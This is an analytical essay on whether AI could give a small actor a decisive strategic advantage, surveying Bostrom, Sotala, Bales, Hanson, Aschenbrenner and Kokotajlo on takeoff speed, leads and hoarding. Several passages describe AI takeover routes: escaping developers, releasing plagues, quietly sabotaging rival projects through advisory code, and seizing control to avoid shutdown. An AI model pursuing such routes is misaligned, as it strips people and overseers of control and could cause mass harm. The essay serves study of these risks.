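# Decisive Strategic Advantage from AI: Whether a Small, Initially Weak Actor Could Take Over the World

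## What a decisive strategic advantage is

A decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which is about what might happen once somebody builds a machine far more intelligent than people. Bostrom worried that the first such machine, or whoever controlled it, might pull so far ahead that nobody else would have a say in the future. Other writers now also apply the term to governments, companies and groups of AI systems.

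The idea is older than the term, as Govind Pimpale recounts in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than people would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a smarter one, until machines far surpassed humans. The novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the argument in the 1990s and influenced both Bostrom and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Military strategists faced a similar situation in the early Cold War, when only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Some senior officers wanted to strike the Soviet Union before that changed.

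In current policy debate, the term usually comes up in discussions of great powers. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2026) defines the "dominance doctrine" as the belief that the first actor to build superintelligence will gain overwhelming military and economic superiority over everyone else. A superpower, however, already has an army, a treasury and a good part of the world's computing power. The claim that AI could give the same superiority to an actor that starts with next to nothing is much bolder.

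### The definition, part by part

Bostrom defines a DSA as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient" for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". Whether an actor has a DSA depends on what others have. The EA Forum's wiki entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but would not be enough today. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of a reading guide to Bostrom's book, Katja Grace (2014) says that a project gets a DSA if its capability exceeds that of other projects by a wide enough margin. AI could therefore improve enormously without bringing anyone closer to a DSA, if everyone's AI improved together.

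A DSA is also a capability, which its holder may or may not use. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo points out that an actor able to take over the world might be too cautious or too ethical to try, or might try and fail through bad luck. Pimpale prefers a definition that includes willingness. A terrorist group might be willing to use a bioweapon that killed 99% of humanity and spared a chosen few, but no democracy would use it, even in retaliation, so Pimpale denies that it could give a democracy a DSA. Under Pimpale's definition, an actor has a DSA if it has both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues its own development.

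That test is sensible for ranking weapons, but it means an election could create or abolish a DSA overnight without any change in the weapons. Bostrom's narrower notion is better because it lets us be right about what AI would make possible even if we are wrong about what anyone would do with it.

Dominating the world is much harder than causing mass destruction. As Kaj Sotala (2018) observes in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, anyone with authority over a nuclear arsenal could start a third world war without superhuman intelligence. Deterrence keeps them from ruling the world, since the victim of a first strike would still have enough weapons to do unacceptable damage in return. An actor seeking domination would have to prevent or survive this retaliation. Pimpale lists possible ways to do so: destroying the other side's missiles and submarines,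 killing the leaders who would order the retaliation, or using missile defenses and shelters to survive it. According to the EA Forum entry, domination may also require safety from future attacks.

An AI would also need to be able to keep itself running without people, a requirement that a human government mostly would not face. It would gain little by wiping out civilization if it relied on people to run the power plants that supply its electricity. In Sotala's earlier essay *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, the AI that releases deadly plagues therefore also needs moderate skill in logistics and production, so that it can build its own infrastructure and take over abandoned facilities.

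### Singletons and takeoffs

A DSA makes a singleton possible. Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background conditions and otherwise stayed almost invisible. Bostrom also allows for a singleton without any government, in which everyone has adopted one moral code that rewards those who keep it and is strict enough to coordinate the whole world. The inhabitants of a singleton may still pursue quite different goals, as people do in a liberal state.

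A singleton can form without any actor having a DSA. Nations might create a world republic by treaty, for example, even if none of them had ever been able to conquer the rest. An actor with a DSA might also decline to use it, leaving the world as divided as before. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton, partly because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states. This forecast concerns the very long run, and it could come true even if no AI project ever gained a DSA.

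Whether one project can gain a decisive lead depends partly on the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast or hard takeoff lasts hours to months, too short for rivals to respond. A soft or gradual takeoff takes years and involves many actors. Kokotajlo describes it as roughly the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed.

Definitions of "slow" and "fast" takeoff vary. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (Matthew Barnett, 2020) collects the competing definitions, because Barnett found that people arguing about the terms often meant something unexpected by them. On Bostrom's scale, as Grace summarizes it in *Superintelligence 6*, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano instead uses economic growth, and calls takeoff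 slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff in this sense involves rapid growth, since an economy growing at 3% a year needs about 23 years to double.

The speed of AI progress also doesn't determine how far ahead the leader gets. In Barnett's account, the economist Robin Hanson thinks machine intelligence could make the economy double within months, but expects no single project to outstrip the rest of the world. Sotala calls this a collective takeoff, as opposed to an individual takeoff, in which one project does pull ahead. If Hanson is right, the world could change beyond recognition in a few years without anyone ever having a DSA.

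### Catastrophe without domination

An AI does not need a DSA to do terrible harm. If it launched an attack meant to destroy civilization, killed a large part of humanity and perished in the process, the outcome would not meet Bostrom's definition, because nobody would dominate the world afterwards. To cover such cases, Sotala uses a weaker notion, the major strategic advantage, which is an advantage "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". A catastrophe here means serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, with ten million or more deaths.

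The lower threshold matters because an AI might not wait until it was sure of winning. Sotala imagines two AI systems, each of which could reach a DSA if it prepared long enough. The longer one prepares, the more likely the other is to move first, so each has reason to act when its overall chance of success is best, even if that chance is slim. With many such systems, this might lead to what Sotala calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", in which one prototype after another attacks despite poor odds and does catastrophic damage before anyone contains it.

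An AI's goals also affect how capable it must be. A system that cared only about calculating the digits of pi could use a plague to take control. One that wanted people now alive to be happy would need a gentler method, which Sotala expects may require more sophisticated abilities.

The idea of a major strategic advantage is probably more useful than that of a decisive one for somebody deciding how much to fear AI. But we can learn little from it about who would be in charge afterwards, because evidence that an AI could kill ten million people is not evidence that it could rule the survivors.

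### What "taking over" could mean

What it would mean to rule the rest depends on the kind of power involved. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes two senses of power. Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things, which both money and technology confer. Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not. One person can gain power-to without anyone else losing out. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may grow rich and also leave everyone else healthier and more capable. But when someone holds illegitimate power-over, somebody else is always subjected to it.

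Money, computing and similar resources help with almost any goal, which is the usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power. This is a reason to expect them to seek power-to, but it does not show that people would lose anything as a result. Bales suggests several ways they could. The AI might take scarce resources, or reshape the world in ways that suit people less well. It might also want control over people, to use their labor or to keep them from switching it off.

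Bales then distinguishes three kinds of loss that people could suffer. Under domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over them. A good basketball coach has power over the team without dominating it, because that power is legitimate. Incapacitation takes away people's ability to build a decent life, with food, shelter and friends. Disenfranchisement takes away humanity's influence over the decisions that shape civilization. An AI that ran the world and paid its human workers well might disenfranchise people without incapacitating them.

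World domination in Bostrom's sense comes closest to disenfranchisement, but the two match only roughly. Bales uses that word only for cases where humans no longer play the central role, so a human dictator who ruled the world with the help of AI would not have disenfranchised humanity as a species. Everyone else would still have lost their say, which Bales counts as another kind of disempowerment. Bales, drawing on the philosopher Philip Pettit, also allows that one party can dominate another merely by being able to control it. If so, the holder of a DSA might dominate everyone without ever using it.

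Bales does not think any of this is inevitable. An AI with a narrow goal, such as giving advice on one stock trade within the next minute, would have little reason to steer civilization. Long-term, large-scale goals are more worrying. Controlling people would also benefit an AI only if its abilities fell within a certain range. A weak system could not gain control, and a strong enough one might not benefit from human labor or be threatened by human anger. Even within that range, trade may serve the AI better than force, since people would fight back with whatever AI they still controlled. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting AI to gain so much power remains speculative.

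### Three questions in one

The phrase "AI could take over the world" combines three separate questions: how large the actor is at the start, whether it is one agent or a group, and how it gets from its starting position to control of the world.

An actor's starting share is the fraction of the world's wealth, computing power and force that it holds before AI changes its position. Grace illustrated why this matters in reply to a reader of the guide who suggested that the United States could have used its first atom bombs to dominate the world. Grace replied that this might be true, but that the United States was already a large fraction of the world, and a small group inside it would have found the same thing hard. To match everyone else's output, an actor with a share *s* of the world's resources has to become (1 − *s*)/*s* times as productive as the others, which is 9,999 times for a share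 of one ten-thousandth. In a guest contribution to Grace's guide, Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase, and thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely. The calculation assumes that the actor must outproduce the world, and one that could steal, persuade or recruit might need a far smaller increase.

The second question is about unity, the degree to which a group's members act as one agent with one goal. Grace distinguishes the people who work on a project from the people who control it, and the second group may be tiny. Unity can also fail after a victory. Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligence turns it against the state that paid for it. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, asks whether the entire world economy counts as a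 project with a DSA today, but is reluctant to say yes because almost everyone is part of the economy, whereas only a few people would control even a broad coalition's AI project.

Sotala lists several ways an AI might gain power. It might escape from its developers, or they might release it for profit or out of conviction. It might also stay formally confined but be in charge anyway, because its advice had always been right and nobody dared to ignore it. Pimpale adds a peaceful route, an enforceable treaty that puts the leaders of a joint international project in command of the most advanced AI. Kokotajlo stresses that small entities often gain control of large ones, and imagines a company capturing the US government through lobbying and activism rather than fighting it.

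Actors can differ in their starting share, their unity and their route to power. A single AI system with no property starts with almost nothing. It may be highly unified, but it would have to gain power by using other people's money, machines and trust. A leading AI company starts with capital, data centers and political contacts, though these are a small part of the world's total, and its staff, managers and investors may want different things. It could grow by selling its discoveries or by keeping them for its own use. In one of Sotala's scenarios, Google follows the guidance of an AI adviser whose code quietly sabotages other people's AI projects until Google is the dominant world power. A coalition that holds 99% of the world's wealth has very little left to take, but it would have difficulty getting so many members to act as one.

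The coalition has nearly all the world's wealth and could dominate everyone else with or without AI, so it would be unsurprising if it did. It would be astonishing if the lone system did, because it starts with nothing and all the power it needed to rule the world would have to come from AI.

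## The case that the first project to reach superintelligence wins

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether one AI project could get far enough ahead of the others to dictate the future. The answer depends mainly on how long the takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence lasts, and on the first project's lead, which is the time the next project needs to reach the point where the first is now. If the takeoff is shorter than the lead, the first project will complete it before the second has begun its own.

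### Comparing the gap with the takeoff

To estimate how long leads usually last, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build during the Cold War. The second country got the fission bomb about 49 months after the first, the fusion bomb after 36 months, and missiles with several independently aimed warheads after 60. The gap was only about four months for satellites and for intercontinental missiles, and one month for sending a person into space. Bostrom concluded that gaps of a few months to a few years are typical, which is longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. But half of these gaps were about four months or less, so with a lead that short, a follower could start its own takeoff before a leader's six-month takeoff ended. All six gaps were between superpowers, so they are weak evidence of how far ahead a small team could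 get.

Suppose the leader is six months ahead. If takeoff lasts one month, the leader finishes five months before the follower starts. If it lasts ten years, the follower is nine and a half years into its own takeoff when the leader finishes, and probably has most of the same technology. If it lasts one year, the follower is halfway through at that point, and the outcome depends on when in the year most of the progress happens.

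Bostrom thought it might well happen near the end. In the book's version of the one-year case, the AI takes nine months to get from human level to the "crossover", the point beyond which the system does more to improve itself than everyone else does. It then takes three months to become strongly superintelligent. The leader therefore finishes three months before the follower reaches the crossover. Bostrom compares the projects to two cyclists climbing a hill, who draw apart when the first goes over the top and speeds up.

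The acceleration comes from a feedback loop. In Bostrom's equation, how fast a system improves equals optimization power (the skilled effort put into improving it) divided by recalcitrance (how hard it is to improve). At first, programmers and the wider world supply nearly all of the effort. After the crossover, the AI supplies most of it, so each improvement speeds up the next. Bostrom also gave reasons why recalcitrance might be low around human level. For example, the project could buy more computers, and an AI that read quickly could master the Library of Congress within a few weeks.

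In one of Bostrom's models, a system doubles in capability every 18 months while people do the work. After the crossover, the next doubling takes only 7.5 months, and within 17.9 months the system is a thousand times as capable. If a second project follows the same curve six months behind, the leader is only about 26% more capable than the follower when the leader reaches the crossover. By the time the leader has grown a thousandfold, it is about 260 times as capable as the follower, although its lead is still six months. We shouldn't take the numbers too seriously, since the curve reaches infinity after 18 months and the comparison assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. But the model shows how a modest lead could become decisive even in a takeoff that lasts more than a year.

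### What could widen or narrow the gap

Followers usually learn from leaders. They can copy ideas, use published research or spy, and just knowing that something is possible encourages them to try it. Governments might also tax the leader, seize its assets or break it up under antitrust law.

Bostrom thought that copying might get harder once the leader was far enough ahead, because a project that lags too far behind may be unable to use discoveries made on much more advanced equipment. The leader might also get better at keeping secrets, or sabotage its competitors. As human organizations grow, their employees may want different things from their employer, and competitors can bribe them or hire them away. If the leader were itself an AI, it could avoid some of these problems because its parts need not have any preferences of their own.

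Even a rival who could see what the leader was doing might lose time. Bostrom thought a project on the wrong track could need many months to switch to a better approach. A reader of Grace's guide doubted this, since a government with access to the leader's code could run it. Another reader answered that the government might take a while to realize its own approach was losing, and that the code might not suit its computers.

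In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom argued that whoever has an idea first may have a short monopoly even after publishing it, because others need time to copy and apply it. Openness would still narrow the gaps between competitors, and it might reduce the chance that a small group could keep the benefits of AI for itself.

### Why the winner could be small

Bostrom expected some routes to superintelligence to require a large, well-funded project. Simulating a human brain in detail or improving human biology would take a lot of equipment and many kinds of expertise. He was much less certain about AI, which might need a very large research program but might also be built by a small group, and he would not rule out a lone hacker. A small project would have its best chance if decades of published research had left only one crucial idea to find and the finished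 system were simple, rather than made of many parts that needed careful tuning.

According to Bostrom, a project whose AI ran on a PC could scale it up by a factor of thousands for a million dollars. Governments would probably want to nationalize any project they thought was close to takeoff, but this one might escape their notice. Bostrom wrote that AI research "requires only a personal computer", and a secret project could pass itself off as ordinary software development. After the crossover, the AI would be doing most of the work, so the size of the human team would hardly matter. On this view, a few people could beat much richer competitors by finding the last missing idea first and keeping it secret until the takeoff was over.

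Grace noticed a difficulty with the period before the crossover. If most of the leading system's improvement still comes from the rest of the world, then the rest of the world is presumably improving about as fast. The small project's lead would have to come from knowledge that others didn't have.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson has long argued that no small project could know that much. In 2008 he and Yudkowsky debated this in a series of blog posts, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for an AI improving itself very quickly.) Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company whose tools are good for improving one another. UberTool keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance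 of working.

In Hanson's view, the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart came closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team could show an audience the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It then lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, without having become radically productive even at improving its own tools. Hanson thought this was because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

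Hanson made the same objection to *Superintelligence* in *I Still Don't Get Foom*, a 2014 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He argues that intelligence is just the ability to do many mental tasks, and that a system that does them well probably needs thousands of good modules. To overtake everyone, a project would need much better versions of a great many modules while the rest of the world was also improving its software and selling the results. A project that kept its discoveries secret would stop others from building on them, but would also give up the revenue it needed to grow. Feedback wouldn't help it much either if better software sped up everyone else's work nearly as much as its own. Hanson compares Bostrom's small project to a blacksmith in the year 1000 who forges "industry" alone, when real industry needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

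Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's team lacked recursivity, the debate's term for how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own resources or design. Engelbart's tools helped people work but left the people much the same, whereas an AI that improved its own design would be changing the inventor itself.

Christiano, who mostly sides with Hanson, allowed for another way a small actor could win. In a comment on Grace's guide, he imagined AI research abruptly going from a small part of what matters in the world to nearly all of it. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources might then hold 90%, because everyone had been valuing the wrong things. This would work only if it came as a surprise, since investors and governments who saw it coming would move their money into AI first.

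Hanson's 2014 forecast that software might rival human abilities "in centuries" now looks too slow. The picture of separate modules also fits current AI poorly, since a single language model learns thousands of skills from one training process, without anyone building each skill by hand. And in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that innovation is mostly lots of little things but includes a few bigger ones, and Bostrom's argument may need only one of the bigger ones.

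The objection about resources is stronger. Hanson observed in the 2014 post that good software ideas usually have to wait until hardware is cheap enough to support them. If that is true of AI, a clever idea does not help a small team much until the team can afford the hardware, and a richer competitor may be able to afford it first.

### The argument applied to states

The same comparison of gap and takeoff applies to governments, which have much more money than Bostrom's hacker. Three years before *Superintelligence* came out, Shulman (2011) argued that if an intelligence explosion sped up progress enough, the leading power could make its monopoly on the technology permanent. Doing so would require far less money and cause far fewer deaths than preserving the US nuclear monopoly of 1945–1949 would have. States that distrusted one another would therefore push AI research forward and try to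 control any system that might set off such an explosion.

The best-known version of this argument comes from the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. The chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* uses the Gulf War to illustrate what a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition defeated it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. He adds that a lead of "mere months" might be enough if the intelligence explosion is rapid.

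The claim that a lead of years would be decisive needs different assumptions from the claim that a lead of months would be. If a century of progress happens in a decade, each year brings ten years of progress. At that rate, a lead of two or three years equals the coalition's 20 to 30 year lead over Iraq, but a lead of three months equals only two and a half years. A lead of months is decisive only if the leader gets from roughly human-level AI to substantially superhuman AI in that time, as Aschenbrenner says, which is Bostrom's fast takeoff. The coalition was also far richer than Iraq, so the war is poor evidence of what better technology could do for an actor that started out weak.

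Aschenbrenner did not think an American lead was safe. He thought China might build data centers faster and steal the key algorithms, or steal the finished model and start an intelligence explosion of its own.

Amadori and colleagues call this family of views the dominance doctrine and break it into three steps. The leader automates AI research and gains an advantage that nobody can close, uses it to develop new weapons and defenses, and then uses those to shut down everyone else's AI programs. In this account, any gap can only grow once AI does the research. This is a stronger claim than Bostrom's because it leaves little room for a follower to catch up through copying or theft. Companies have used the idea too. Amadori and colleagues quote an Anthropic pitch deck, reported by TechCrunch, which predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025/26 would be "too far ahead for anyone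 to catch up".

They contrast it with two rival doctrines. People who hold the extinction doctrine largely agree about how fast and how far AI will advance, but they expect humanity to lose control of it, so the country that won the race would not benefit. Those who hold the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much of people's work without giving any one actor the military technology to defeat all the others. Bostrom's argument is compatible with either the first doctrine or the extinction doctrine, because it concerns how far ahead the winning project gets, not whether its owners can control what they have built.

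### What large computing budgets changed

Bostrom's small project depended on cheap computing. In 2024 Aschenbrenner projected training clusters that would cost more than $100 billion within a few years, followed by a trillion-dollar cluster that would use 100 gigawatts of power. Expanding a $100 billion cluster a thousandfold would cost $100 trillion, which is close to the world's annual economic output. *Superintelligence* had already mentioned that the first human-level AI might come from a large project with expensive supercomputers that nobody could scale up cheaply, and gave this as a reason not to rule out a slow takeoff.

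Takeoff may also be slower because language models need long training runs. Pimpale explains that many people who thought about superintelligence in the early 2010s expected programmers to write it more or less explicitly, like an old-fashioned chess engine. Such a program could go through new versions very quickly. Pimpale infers that a takeoff based on language models would instead last months to years, with several projects under way at once.

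An AI that reached human level would also no longer gain much from reading the Library of Congress. Bostrom expected a sudden gain if the AI had not already absorbed what people had written, but developers train language models on much of the internet from the start, so most of that gain comes before human level. A project that needs a power station is also much harder to hide than one that needs a PC, so governments that wanted to nationalize or sabotage it would know where to find it.

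All of this makes it less likely that the first project will be small, but good ideas could still make up for some missing hardware. Aschenbrenner thought that better algorithms might soon help American labs as much as a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. With a 100-fold advantage, a team with $1 billion of computing could match a competitor with $100 billion. This might let a well-funded startup win, but a hacker with a PC would still be very unlikely to.

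Takeoff could also speed up again. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, argues that AI able to substitute for human researchers would probably compress decades of technological progress into years or months. If some of that progress made training much cheaper, the size of the first cluster would matter less. But the leading projects would probably benefit first, since they would have the most computers to run the AI researchers on.

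The high cost of training limits who can build the first superintelligence more than it limits who can end up controlling it. A thief who copied the finished model would avoid that cost, but would still have to pay to run the model at scale. A few executives might control a project funded with hundreds of billions of dollars of other people's money. The AI itself, if it sought control, would already be running on some of the world's most powerful computers.

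## The case that a gradual takeoff can still produce a winner

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that a gradual takeoff could still produce a single winner. People who doubt that takeoff will be fast often conclude that no single project will win, because if AI improves steadily in many companies and countries at once, somebody will always be only slightly behind the leader, and the followers can join forces against it. Kokotajlo accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's claim that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He still estimated a chance of 30% or more that one AI project, or one AI, would become able to take over the world.

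Kokotajlo worried that an AI with its own goals might use this ability to take over from inside the leading project. He didn't expect a group of people to use it. A project that kept its AI under control might decide not to take over and instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorized AI projects.

The argument has four premises. First, in the industrial era, a country with a 30-year lead in technology could have conquered the rest of the world. Second, when progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years is enough. Third, leads of that length are common. Fourth, a project can keep its lead during the takeoff by hoarding its discoveries for its own use instead of selling or publishing them. Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in the reasoning about hoarding but still accepts the rest.

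### A 30-year lead in the industrial era

Kokotajlo compares the military strength of countries using Elo ratings, which are used to compare chess players. A player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game, or about 0.91 for a 400-point advantage. By Kokotajlo's rough guesses, Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than Poland, and the Axis powers in 1941 were about 300 points weaker than the rest of the world combined. A 300-point disadvantage would give the Axis a 15% chance of winning.

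We can also use the ratings to compare countries from different times. Kokotajlo guesses that if the whole of 1939 Germany had gone back to 1910, it would have been about 400 points stronger than every country of 1910 combined. More generally, he claims that several times in the last 300 years, the most powerful state could have taken over the entire world of 30 years earlier.

Most of the evidence that a gradual takeoff can still produce a winner comes from weapons. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, by which Kokotajlo means that one new ship could have defeated the entire old fleet. Those steamships were out of date a decade or so later. In a dogfight between planes built 30 years apart, the newer planes could keep shooting down the older ones until the newer planes ran out of ammunition. Kokotajlo also points to colonialism, in which small, technologically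 advanced countries repeatedly beat huge empires. Any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the others had not been in the way.

A reader of the essay objected that Germany, sent back to 1910, would have lost its trading partners. It had gone to war in 1939 without large reserves of fuel or munitions, and until 1941 it bought supplies from the Soviet Union that tsarist Russia could not have provided. Kokotajlo replied that Germany could have conquered western Europe before its economy collapsed and then used the factories there, or could have reorganized its own economy within a year or two. The reader thought the factories of 1910 could not have made enough fuel and steel of the right quality, so Germany would have conquered Europe as fast as its tanks could advance, but only until they ran out of fuel. Kokotajlo, who called himself "just an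 armchair general", conceded that this might be right.

The objection depends partly on the time travel. A country that pulled 30 years ahead in the ordinary way would have built its refineries and steelworks along with its tanks. But it would still need raw materials from abroad, and countries that feared it could refuse to sell them.

The same reader brought up Afghanistan. When the United States invaded, most of the serious weapons in the country were left over from the war with the Soviet Union, which had ended in 1989. The Americans had close to a 30-year lead and far more of everything else, and the war still ended in political defeat. Kokotajlo agreed, but wasn't sure what it meant for AI. The example is at least a reason to doubt that winning battles is enough for world domination, since the winner also has to get people to do what it wants afterwards.

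Another reader noticed that whenever one navy introduced a new type of battleship, every country with good enough shipyards began building it too, and the arms race started again from scratch. A better design didn't help much for long, because what mattered was the capacity to build it. If the same is true of AI, a leader whose advantage is in ideas may be easier to catch than one whose advantage is in data centers and factories.

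The countries in Kokotajlo's examples were also great powers, but the argument is supposed to apply to AI companies too. A third reader suggested that the right comparison was with a country that had one company 30 years ahead of the world, and thought the argument still held. But a German company sent from 1939 to 1910 would have had valuable patents and no army. That seems to me a large difference, and the essay gives little reason to think the argument survives it.

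### From 30 years to a few months

If progress is *s* times faster than in the industrial era, Kokotajlo's second premise implies that a DSA requires a lead of about 30/*s* years. That is 3 years if progress is 10 times faster, and a little under four months if it is 100 times faster. Aschenbrenner later used a similar conversion, starting from the Gulf War, to arrive at a lead of one to three years.

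Kokotajlo calls the proportional rule a plausible conjecture. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo supports it by arguing that for much of history a 30-year lead was probably not enough to conquer the world, but during and after the Industrial Revolution it probably was. So the necessary lead seems to have shortened once before, when progress sped up.

The rule works only if everything that matters in a war speeds up by about the same factor. Suppose AI makes weapons design 100 times faster but factory construction only 10 times faster. A country four months ahead in weapons design might spend the whole four months building the first production line. By the time it had a useful number of the weapons, its competitors would have the designs too. A three-year lead in a slower takeoff would be easier to use, because the country would have time to build the factories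 and weapons.

The third premise is that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are common. Kokotajlo thought that a gap of about a year was normal for technology projects, especially the few with enormous budgets, and noted that the Soviet Union built an atomic bomb four years after the United States despite having spies inside the Manhattan Project. His estimate fits fairly well with Bostrom's conclusion from the Cold War that gaps of a few months to a few years are typical.

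Kokotajlo also asked online for examples of projects three or more years ahead of their competitors. One person suggested Google, because even a competitor with unlimited money would need more than three years to copy its search engine and the infrastructure behind it. Another warned that a product can be far better than its competitors without any lead in technology. For example, some commercial databases are many times more efficient than the free ones, mainly because they are well designed. Kokotajlo admitted to not having investigated the matter in detail, but the premise only requires such leads to be fairly common, and it would be surprising if they weren't.

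### Why the leader need not outpace everyone combined

When Kokotajlo told people that one project might get a DSA in a gradual takeoff, they often answered that it would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. A superintelligence might do that in a world of ordinary humans, they said, but in a gradual takeoff the rest of the world would have advanced AI too.

Kokotajlo replied with a simple model in which several projects make discoveries, each at its own rate. A project can publish a discovery or hoard it. Each project can use every published discovery plus the ones it has hoarded.

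Suppose ten projects all keep their discoveries secret. The leader makes 12 discoveries a year and each of the other nine makes 10. Together the nine make 90, more than seven times as many as the leader, but none of them can use what the others find, so the leader's lead over each grows by two discoveries a year. If having more discoveries also helps a project make new ones faster, the lead grows even more quickly.

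A project can be ahead of each of its nine competitors without being able to beat all nine together, so Kokotajlo's argument needs the historical premise. If a 30-year lead would have let one country defeat all the others combined, then a project equally far ahead of its nearest competitor could do the same, however much its competitors were discovering between them.

The model also assumes that the others don't share their discoveries. Kokotajlo thought a coalition to share AI research would be harder to hold together than an ordinary trade alliance, because AI progress depends heavily on a few very smart people talking face to face. The second to tenth most powerful countries could ally against the most powerful one today, but they usually don't. Kokotajlo expected two or three coalitions of similar strength instead. If one coalition did pull ahead, it would itself be a project with a DSA.

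Christiano disagreed, arguing that AI progress comes mostly from computing power, energy, data and other software, and that individual insights will become less important as AI becomes a larger part of the economy. On this view, a coalition against the leader would look much like the existing world economy, in which companies sell things to one another without a special agreement. Kokotajlo answered that one corporation can keep secrets from the rest of the economy, but millions of people in thousands of companies could hardly keep secrets from one powerful corporation. They would need something like a worldwide embargo, and anyone with enough political power to enforce that could shut the corporation down instead.

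The growth of computing budgets since 2019 supports Christiano's view that hardware is important. It makes a small group of smart people less important to the argument, but it doesn't settle whether the followers would work together.

### Keeping secrets for long enough

A project that hoards its advances has to prevent leaks and fund itself. Kokotajlo argued that AI might speed up research 10 to 100 times without speeding up spying nearly as much, because people would still work in the same kinds of companies and governments, and a spy would still need years to rise through an organization. New technology might make spying easier or harder. If secrets leak at roughly the present rate, a project could easily go 0.3 years without a serious leak, and possibly three.

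England tried something similar during the Industrial Revolution. It passed laws to keep its new technology from leaving the country, but spies and entrepreneurs carried blueprints and expertise past customs officials. Kokotajlo didn't find this discouraging, because England was trying to keep the secrets of a whole economy for decades, and an AI company would only have to keep its own for a few years.

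One reader added that a short lead might protect the leader even if somebody stole its code. A country that copied a steam engine had 30 years to learn to build and use it, but a thief with only 0.3 years might not learn to use the leader's software as well as the leader. Another reader replied that AI would probably speed up the learning too.

Kokotajlo pointed out that AI companies often go for years without a profit. At the time, Google's sister company DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year. Kokotajlo thought a leading project could run for about five years on money from investors, a parent company or a government.

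Kokotajlo then described how this might happen. Early in the takeoff, the leading AI companies "go quiet", using everyone else's published research but no longer publishing their own. Some get huge investments, and others come under government control with practically unlimited funding. The leader starts a year ahead. Leaks and sales reduce this lead to six months, but by then progress is so fast that six months is equivalent to 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution.

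This last figure is too high. Six months of progress at 10 to 100 times the old speed equals 5 to 50 years at the old speed. The leader in the story would match the 30-year lead only if progress were at least 60 times faster, which is in the upper part of Christiano's range.

### A company that refuses to sell

Christiano's main objection, like one of Hanson's, was that hoarding discoveries means giving up revenue. A company that hoards still has to buy chips, electricity and other people's technology, so it needs money from another source. Christiano thought AI projects could hoard without losing much in 2019 because they weren't yet making anything of much value. Once AI was valuable enough to speed up the whole economy, he thought, projects that traded would grow radically faster than those that used their discoveries only in house.

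Christiano also thought that the model of hoarded and public discoveries left out trade. Most companies routinely pay to use other companies' private discoveries. A project that won't sell anything has less to pay with, so it can use fewer discoveries than its competitors, even if nobody else can use its own discoveries.

Kokotajlo first replied that investors would be happy to support a company that seemed to be a few years from human-level AI, and that militaries routinely hoard technology. But fast growth makes an investor's money less useful over time. If an investor sets aside enough to match a competitor's annual budget, and that budget doubles every year, the same sum will cover only an eighth of it after three years. Kokotajlo accepted this point. The hoarding project might still know more than anyone else, but its lead would shrink as its share of the money shrank.

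Christiano added that a company whose technology made it much more productive than everyone else could take over the world just by selling its products. Kokotajlo doubted this, because a company that successful would attract attention, and a government would tax or nationalize it, or somebody would copy it.

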